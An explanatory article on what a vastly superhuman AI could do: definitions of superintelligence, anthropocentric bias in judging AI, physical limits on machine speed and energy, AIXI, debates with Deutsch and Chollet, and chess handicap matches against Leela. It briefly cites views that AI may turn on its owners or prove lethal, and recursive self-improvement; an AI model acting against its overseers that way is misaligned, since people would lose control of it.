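# What a vastly superhuman AI system could do, and how well people can judge it

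## What is a vastly superhuman AI system, and what is an anthropocentric expectation of it?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts in virtually every field. Writers usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Both ideas were once pure speculation, but many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI in the coming decade, and politicians have begun to respond. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress said they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

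People can judge what a vastly superhuman AI system could do only from human minds and from machines that are far less capable. Some researchers think this leads people to expect far too little. Others think that claims about superintelligence go beyond what any machine could do.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can. He declined to guess what principles those later machines would follow, but he thought people would probably build the first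 one in their own image.

"Far surpass" leaves open in what way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), separated three.

A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom gives the example of a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a person's brain) running at ten thousand times the speed of the original. It would finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This is about right, since four years is about 35,000 hours, which at that speed becomes three and a half. Bostrom adds that if a friend dropped a teacup, the fast mind would watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (An hour or so would be nearer, since a cup takes about half a second to fall from a table.) The cup seems to fall slowly because the outside world does not speed up along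 with the mind. A thesis in mathematics might well take an afternoon, but one in cell biology would take longer because the cells would still grow at their normal rate.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains, a definition that *Collective superintelligence* takes from Bostrom. Companies and academic fields are collective intelligences that fall short of this. Millions of copies of one good programmer, each checking a different part of the world's software for errors, would be an example of a collective superintelligence. This form suits work that can be split into pieces. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives finding a single fact on the internet as an example of work that does not split. A person running at ten times normal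 speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side do only a bit better than one.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (*Quality superintelligence*, another summary of Bostrom's terms). Bostrom explained it by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee sped up ten thousand times would still not produce a thesis, nor would a million chimpanzees. This is the hardest of the three forms to picture, because by definition it does things that people cannot do at all. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually build the others, so the differences between them may matter most at the start.

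### Where to set the bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed threshold. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, for a far more capable one. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With twenty thousand experts, that means surpassing 200,000 person-years of work in about a year or less.

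A single AI system may run as millions of instances at once, as today's language models do, so it is hard to say whether it counts as one worker or a workforce. Genewein and colleagues avoid this question by requiring the system to outperform groups of people as well as individuals. Other definitions compare the system with people one by one. In the "levels of AGI" scheme that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints, a system at the top level outperforms 100% of humans. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, by contrast, gave CBS News the example of an AI smarter than all eight billion people together.

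Fixing the date at 2010 also keeps the human standard from rising as better tools let people do more. Without a fixed date, a group of experts could, in the extreme case, meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

The definition also excludes systems that excel in only one field, however far they surpass the best humans in it. Examples are AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Without this requirement for breadth, pocket calculators would have counted as superintelligent decades ago, because they do long division better than anyone.

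Some researchers reject the demand for breadth altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. They argue that, with finite resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that tries to cover them all. The theorem is a strong objection to requiring "literally anything computable", but a much weaker one to the DeepMind definition, which covers only the tasks and domains people care about, a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems. The argument about finite resources still applies to that definition, so the first system to meet it may look more like a collection of specialists than a single generalist.

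*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not fully general, so a truly general machine could take all three of Bostrom's forms and AGI would be superintelligence. Most recent writers distinguish the two. The threshold remains a thought experiment, since nobody is going to assemble twenty thousand experts and restrict them to older equipment to run the comparison.

### Two different mistakes

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as motives or ways of thinking, to something that is not human. An anthropocentric expectation is a prediction about AI that uses what people can do, what they find hard or the work they do now as the standard. People often confuse the two.

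Predicting that AI systems will come to resent working without pay and turn on their owners is anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this prediction, even though Yudkowsky and Soares do expect AI to be lethal. The supplement's chess example shows the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a machine can't do a task because it lacks human traits. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous and spoke of intuition and imagination. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that he thought chess required both. IBM's Deep Blue had neither and instead searched through enormous numbers of positions, scoring them in a fairly crude way. In 1996 it found a pawn sacrifice that Kasparov called "wonderful", and a year later it beat him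 in a match.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, find the same pattern in published research. One team had reported that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers make this error while trying to avoid anthropomorphism. That seems right, because someone wary of overestimating a model will tend to accept any failure at face value.

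Anthropocentric expectations come in several forms, and they do not all go wrong in the same direction.

**Measuring on a human scale.** Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by the standards of people, who as a species are bad at it. They add that a program far stronger than Carlsen is no longer especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the wider claim that human intelligence is not general, saying that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of any of these. Both points can be true, but judging how far a machine might exceed people requires comparing it with what people manage within a lifetime. Whether a system counts as "human-level" also depends on which benchmark researchers choose and which people they compare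 it with, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out.

**Assuming human difficulty** is the mistake of thinking that tasks hard for people must be hard for a machine, and that tasks easy for people must be easy for it. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed long ago that high-level reasoning was far easier to achieve in computers than perception, which toddlers manage. The assumption can lead people to overrate a machine as well as underrate it. For example, someone who sees a system prove a theorem will naturally trust it to count, but it may count unreliably. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from one task to another as "dramatically off the mark".

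It is anthropocentric to expect AI systems to be used only for work that people already do. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That covers only work people now pay for, which leaves out anything no person can do. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can be copied exactly, memories included. No company plans to make ten thousand copies of its best engineer on Monday and switch them off on Friday, because no company has ever been able to. A forecast based on which existing jobs a machine could take over will miss such uses.

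### Headroom, bottlenecks and jagged capabilities

How far a machine could exceed people at some task depends first on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful ten-year-old can avoid losing even to a superintelligence. Chess has a good deal, since the best programs play much better than Magnus Carlsen. For most things people care about, such as running a company or designing a drug, nobody knows how much headroom there is.

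A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. If a dinner needs twenty minutes of chopping and then an hour in the oven, a cook who chops ten times faster serves it after 62 minutes instead of 80, and a cook who chops instantly still needs the full hour. Experiments, construction and legal approvals may limit a superintelligence in the same way. Genewein and colleagues expect that if some cognitive tasks still require humans, those tasks would also become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

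A system has jagged capabilities when it outperforms experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. A car's navigation system, for example, can have every road in the country on its map and still direct the driver into a street that any pedestrian can see is closed. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By early 2026, the word "jagged" also appeared in the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by some thirty countries and international bodies, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

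*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical index of jaggedness. For each task, the method subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. It caps each result at a limit, such as three standard deviations either way. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. The paper's example uses two tests. On a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, a difference of 1.99 standard deviations. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. These results give an index of 1.50. The index fell to 0.91 for the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because it did better on the puzzles. Two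 tests are far too few to support a trend, and the paper presents the figures only as an illustration.

The method measures AI systems on a human scale. A perfect score on the competition's fifteen questions is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so even a vastly more capable system could score no higher. The cut-off limits scores on other tests in the same way, and a task that no person can perform has no useful spread of human scores to divide by. Morris and colleagues recognize this difficulty and call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People are jagged too, but the human profile counts as smooth because it is the baseline.

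### The dispute

Those who think human-centred expectations understate a superintelligence usually begin with the narrowness of the human range. Bostrom, quoted in *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, wrote that the gap between a dull person and a clever one looks large to people, but that the two minds are nearly the same on a less parochial view. He thought humans were probably about the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they started one as soon as they were able to. On this view, the human level is not a natural stopping point, and a forecast that pictures a very good scientist working long hours misses most of the difference. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests, as a bare minimum, a large number of systems, each well above the top human expert and thinking at a hundred times human speed. It adds that a superintelligence is by definition unpredictable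 to people. But if nobody can predict what the system would do, then nobody can predict that it would perform impressive feats either, which is a problem for those who expect them.

On the opposing side, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Bostrom of using three different conceptions of intelligence in one book. That would be a serious flaw, because evidence that a machine is intelligent in one sense, such as solving problems set for it, would not establish that it is intelligent in another, such as achieving its goals despite resistance. Other doubters accept that AI will become very capable but expect the world to slow it down. In Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "normal technology" view, as Genewein and colleagues summarise it, AI could have effects about as large as those of the internet or the smartphone, at a pace to which societies can adapt. Genewein and colleagues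 take superintelligence more seriously, but they also warn that far exceeding the human level would not make a system all-powerful or guarantee a cure for ageing.

Public argument tends to mix this dispute with a different one, about how near a vastly superhuman system is. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Tegmark were disagreeing about nearness when she told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near general human ability and he said that people are "getting so close to being outsmarted". A person could agree with Mitchell on timing and still think that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would exceed everything people now imagine.

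No vastly superhuman AI system exists to test, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from programs that have surpassed the best humans in a single field, experiments on how people judge machines, and the record of earlier predictions. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways of approaching the system itself. One extends current trends in AI, at the risk that a superintelligence would be quite unlike anything on the trend line. The other works down from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI is well understood, but no computer could ever run it, and any machine that someone might build would fall far short of it.

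## How far above the human mind could a machine be?

A machine could surpass the human mind by thinking faster, by being bigger, by running as many copies, or by thinking better. Physics limits speed and size, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both limits. Researchers disagree about whether a machine could also think better than people in a way that extra speed and memory would not explain.

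### Speed

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a mind running on existing chips could think 10,000 times faster than a person. A transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. They put the fastest neurons at about a hundred spikes a second. (Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, which would lower the result a little.) At a billion switches a second, a transistor switches ten million times between two spikes. If the machine needed a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of a single spike, it would still do the work of 10,000 spikes in that time.

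A machine that ran at this speed for one day would do 10,000 days of thinking, or about 27 years. In four days it would do more than a century's worth.

The estimate's thousand steps cover only the information that a spike carries, such as how its strength varies along the way, and not the processing that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure for that processing, but they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand steps in sequence, because brains do most of their computing in parallel. The estimate also ignores the time that chips spend fetching data from memory and sending it to one another, and it assumes that someone has found the right program to run. It is good evidence that thought need not be as slow as neurons, but it doesn't predict how fast any particular system will be.

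The distance between a machine's parts also limits its speed, because no signal travels faster than light. A neuron that fires a hundred times a second has ten milliseconds between spikes. At 10,000 times the speed, that interval shrinks to a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. The machine could therefore fill a large building and still keep its parts synchronized. At a million times human speed, light would travel only three metres in the interval, so the machine would have to fit in a room. AISafety.info, an online introduction to AI safety, suggests that an AI "brain" could be the size of a warehouse and that a computer could do the brain's work in a millionth of the time. A single tightly connected mind probably couldn't be both that large and that fast.

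Running a mind faster also takes more computing power. AISafety.info points out that doing the same computation in a millionth of the time takes a million times as much. The computing power a fast mind needs therefore depends on how much one human mind requires at normal speed.

### Energy

The most thorough attempt to answer this is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts. He counted in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The method he trusted most starts with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

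Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. Other methods give a wider spread. Scaling up from models of the retina gives estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on the model. Carlsmith asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative, and he warns that a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

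If a mind running at human speed needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, one running 10,000 times faster would need 10¹⁹. Nvidia's V100, one of Carlsmith's examples of a current chip in 2020, did about 10¹⁴ and cost about $10,000. The faster mind would have needed 100,000 of them, at a cost of $1 billion. Each chip draws up to about 300 watts, so together they would have used about 30 megawatts, as much as a town. Ten thousand human brains, at 20 watts each, use 200 kilowatts. By this estimate, the brain was about 150 times as energy-efficient as a good chip of 2020.

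Both are a long way from the physical limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), notes from Carlsmith's research, give the minimum for one bit as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at this minimum.

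The 7 × 10²¹ figure counts bit erasures and the 10¹⁵ figure counts operations, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the same power could support seven million times as much thought. A multiplication takes in two long numbers and returns one, and an ordinary chip carries it out in many smaller steps, most of which erase information. If each operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts would support 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the limit would be 7,000 times the brain's rate instead of seven million times. But the number of bits erased per operation depends on the machine's design, and a machine that kept its intermediate results and reversed its steps could in principle erase almost none.

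The figure of 10¹⁵ is an estimate of what a computer would need to match the brain, not a count of anything the brain does. Carlsmith used Landauer's principle only to set an upper bound on that requirement. He thought the bound probably held, though he didn't consider the method conclusive.

A machine doesn't have to manage on 20 watts either. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as fifty million brains.

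Two more limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit is the maximum rate at which a given mass can process information, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold, roughly 10⁴² bits for something with the size and mass of a brain. No known design comes near either figure. Genewein and colleagues include both among the limits on a superintelligence, but add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether it could do any particular thing.

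The brain is so far from these limits partly because it evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. Carlsmith lists several. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on the energy from food, and grow and repair itself, all from instructions in a small genome. Its parts are slow and unreliable, and evolution could never scrap the design and start again. AISafety.info adds that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. These constraints are strong reasons to expect that machines can be larger and faster than brains, but they are weaker evidence that the brain's way of thinking is poor, since a small, slow device may still use its resources well.

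### Copying, memory and shared learning

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. A digital mind can take in and put out information much faster than a person can, and today's language models already read several books in seconds. It can speed up its thinking by taking each step faster or by taking more steps at once. It can hold far more in both working memory and long-term memory. It can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running. It can also be copied exactly, which lets its owners pause a copy, store it and restart it when they need it.

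The sixth advantage, shared learning, has no close human equivalent. If many copies have the same structure, each can pass on what it has learned by directly adjusting the others' internal settings. If surgeons could do this, a skill that one of them learned today could be available to every surgeon tomorrow. Sharing records of experience works less well because, as Genewein and colleagues note, watching what another agent did may not be enough to learn how to make good decisions. For example, a medical file may show that patients who got a drug recovered, but not that the doctor gave it only to the patients who looked strongest.

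The number of copies could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, and each copy of an AI system running today could become more copies than there are people. They warn that the trend may not last, and that each copy of a more advanced system may need much more computing power.

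Being digital also has drawbacks. Computing with continuous physical quantities, as brains partly do, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, sees a benefit in people's limited ability to communicate. Because people can take in and pass on so little compared with what their brains process, they have to build compact models of the world and of one another. A machine without this limit might never need to build them, and so might understand less. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of these models, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

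### A scale with a top

Most of the advantages so far are advantages of quantity. To say how much better one mind thinks than another, researchers need a measure that does not depend on human scores. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also co-authors of the DeepMind paper, proposed one in 2007. It scores an agent, meaning anything that acts in pursuit of reward, on every task that a computer could simulate:

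Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which consists of a world and a rule for giving reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment has a weight of 1/1,024 if its shortest program is 10 bits long, and about 1/1,000,000 if that program is 20 bits long. A chess program that plays superbly still scores badly on this measure because it can do nothing else.

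The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. It starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, and that simpler ones are more likely. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the action that leads to the most reward in the long run, averaged over the environments that remain possible. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none does better on the weighted average.

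No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. It also couldn't calculate how simple each environment is. To prove that a program is the shortest one for the job, it would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and the computer couldn't always rule them out, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs eventually stop. The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem, since it depends on K. Some programs approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each steady gain.

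Under this definition, intelligence has a maximum. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment, so no agent can score more than 1. But nobody can calculate how far below the maximum people are, or how much of that gap a machine we could build would close. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to measure usefulness in ours.

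### Is there anything above human understanding?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that the brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program given enough time and memory, and that people can get more of both by using whatever technology the machine uses. Even if certain kinds of understanding needed special hardware that people lack, he says, that hardware could only be another computer, sending signals and adjusting chemicals, so engineers could build a device that did the same and connect it to a person's brain.

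The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. David Deutsch answers in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He therefore calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood.

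Patel doubted that people could expand their speed and memory so easily. He also cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said they could learn to understand it, unless they had brain damage. He said they lack the right "software", meaning knowledge, culture and the desire to learn. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire its neurons in enough detail.

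That guess makes Deutsch's position harder to defend. If apes and people differ mainly in software, then better software can make the difference between cracking nuts and discovering quantum theory, and he has to maintain that no further improvement of that kind is possible. DragonGod, a writer on the forum LessWrong, maintains this on the grounds that nothing is higher than universality. One commenter asked at what IQ a person becomes universal. If there is a sharp line, we should be able to say roughly where it is. Otherwise, some other mind could be further along than the cleverest human. DragonGod conceded that pursuing many lines of thought at once, as an AI might, could be a "qualitatively huge" advantage.

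Other critics, in the comments on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, question whether brains are universal, because a truly universal computer has unlimited memory and a brain does not. A person may never be able to grasp a theory too big to hold in mind. The critics also distinguish carrying out a computation from understanding it. One of them says a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of formal logic correctly without knowing what they were for. Similarly, someone might check every line of a machine's proof without understanding the proof.

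Deutsch's argument counters only the claim that some thoughts are permanently beyond people's reach. He accepts that some puzzles would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. If a person needs 27 years to follow what a machine thought in a day, they can understand the result in principle but hardly in practice. A person given the machine's speed and memory would no longer be the unaided human in the original comparison. So even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, a machine could still vastly outperform them.

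### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a different case for a ceiling. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as natgurlain explains in *The Difference Between Knowing More and Being Smarter*. If two people with the same background take up chess, and one plays well after a hundred games and the other after a thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up equally good.

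An efficiency has a maximum. In a post that Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet says that becoming more intelligent is less like building a taller tower than like "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly round, further polishing makes little difference. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. (IQ scores rank people against other people, so such a score would not mean anything.)

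Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but calls the post "mostly wrong". The theory behind AIXI supports Chollet on one point. It includes a method of prediction that makes the fewest possible mistakes on average, so there is a limit to how much any mind can learn from given data. But this doesn't show that people are close to the limit. The picture of a nearly round ball assumes that they are, and nobody has measured how close they are.

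Efficiency is also different from output, so a limit on efficiency would not, by itself, limit what a machine could do. A ship's engine and a car's engine may turn fuel into motion equally well, but a large ship's engine is hundreds of times more powerful. Carlsmith mentions that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, trained on about five million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. By Chollet's standard the program was a poor learner, yet it became far stronger than any human player.

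There may be no single answer to how far above people a machine could be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

Even for one ability, the size of the gap depends on the scale used to measure it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of Elo chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and 800 points means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves steadily in Elo and exponentially in odds, and neither description is more correct.

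### Where growth could stop

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, is mainly about how fast AI systems might improve if they took over designing their successors. It also lists six levels at which this improvement could stop.

The highest limit on a machine's mind is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, would lose some games stacked against it, and could not predict everything. The next limit down is set by resources. The solar system has one star and the galaxy has about 200 billion. A mind that used the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but it would take a very long time to reach that level.

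The next two levels come from the choice of technology. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may use a chip much less effectively than some other kind of program would. Growth could also stop for lack of training data, since much of what people know about their work and surroundings has never been written down. It could also stall before any of these points because of some weakness in the system that started the process.

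Ord also expects each new generation of AI to take some minimum time to build. This would limit how quickly capability grew, but not how far it could go.

He notes that people sometimes assume, without saying so, that growth would stop only at the highest level, and so treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Growth might stop well below that level, and systems with different initial designs might stop at different levels.

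## What have machines that surpass people in one field shown?

Machines passed the best human players of chess and Go years ago and kept improving, so results from these games show how much better than the best humans it was possible to play. Few other fields have such a long series of measurements.

### How much headroom a game has

Unlike noughts and crosses, English draughts (checkers) once had some room for improvement on the best human play, but machines have used it up. The research group AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, gives 1994 as the year in which a program roughly drew level with the best human. The program, Chinook, drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 the Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team worked out a way of playing that never loses from the starting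 position. No later machine, however intelligent, can beat a player who follows it. A later machine could still beat weaker players more often by leading them into positions where they are likely to make mistakes.

Nobody has solved chess or Go. There must be a best possible way to play each of them, but we don't know how far today's programs fall short of it. We can only measure the headroom that machines have already filled. Chess players do this with the Elo rating system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

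E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the share of the points the player can expect, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If the ratings are equal, D is 0 and E is one half. If the player is rated 800 points higher, the exponent is −2, so E is 1/1.01, or about 99%. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about one point, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

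AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558. That is 676 points above Carlsen's peak, which gives the program an expected score of 98% against him. This lead is about a third of Carlsen's 2,082-point lead over a beginner. The comparison is rough because the program's rating comes from a list for chess computers and Carlsen's comes from human tournaments.

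Normal games are a poor measure of gaps this large. A player 800 points ahead scores 99% and one 1,200 points ahead scores 99.9%, so it would take a great many games to tell them apart. A handicap solves this by making the games close again.

### Playing without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program modelled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Several people working independently of the main project have built versions that start the game with a piece missing. By the traditional count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Between two strong human players, an extra knight at the start should normally decide the game.

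An extra knight often isn't enough to beat the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with fifteen minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. Leela played without one of its knights and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at blitz (games of a few minutes a side), lost by 14 to 2 at the same handicap. He still lost with an extra rook, by 9½ to 4½, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions of the program on his home computers.

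People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes 14 games in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang started a knight ahead of the program. He lost six and drew four of the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move. In the other four, he won one and drew three. Joel Benjamin, another grandmaster, then won a match at slow tournament speed. However, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a post on a computer chess forum, reports that the program scored evenly when it started without its king's-side knight.

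The best test at a slow pace took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money for the human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which by the Elo formula means a lead of 155 points. The program therefore played like someone rated 2321, a good master, while moving at blitz speed in up to a dozen games at once. Many of its opponents were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings, so its true rating was probably higher.

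Kaufman estimates that at tournament speed the program would be evenly matched with an international master, rated about 2400, if it started without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600, if it started without a knight. In blitz it can give up more. In early 2026 he offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games with the program missing its queen and the human missing only a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed slightly more time. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's top blitz players, succeeded, by 20 to 14.

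A perfect opponent would presumably win all of these games. The program wins because people make mistakes, and the builders of the handicap versions have trained and tuned them to keep positions complicated until they do. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook up beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another chess program. The handicap games therefore measure skill at beating people, which may have much more room to improve than skill at chess between two strong machines. Kaufman expects the handicap versions to keep improving much faster than is possible in ordinary chess.

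People who worry about superintelligence sometimes use these matches to argue that a smarter system could win from a weaker position. The matches support that, and many chess players would have found the results hard to believe ten years ago. They also show that a player with a large enough lead and time to think beats a more skilled opponent. We can't infer from chess how much money, equipment or legal authority a given amount of extra intelligence could replace, because both players know the rules and can see the whole board.

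### How wide is the human range?

Some people who expect a great deal from superintelligence, including Bostrom, argue that the difference between a dull person and a clever one is tiny on any wider scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky has drawn this as a line with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, far above a mouse and a chimpanzee. If he is right, a machine that reached the bottom of the human range might soon pass the top.

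AI Impacts tested this idea by looking up how long machines took to get from weak human play to the best human play. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives the dates for Go, and Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives them for the video game StarCraft. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test in which people and programs identify what is in a photograph.

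| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess date is later than Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov because AI Impacts used the date when a program's rating passed every human's. ImageNet is the exception in the table, but its human range is the least certain. The lower end is the median score of five AI Impacts staff and friends, 81%. The upper end is the score of the better of two researchers who had practised, 94.9%.

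Progress was slower in medicine. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers programs that detect an eye disease from photographs. A program from 1996 caught slightly more cases than the average specialist but raised more false alarms. It took until 2016 for a program from Google to do about as well as specialists on both counts, so even a small part of the human range can take twenty years to cross.

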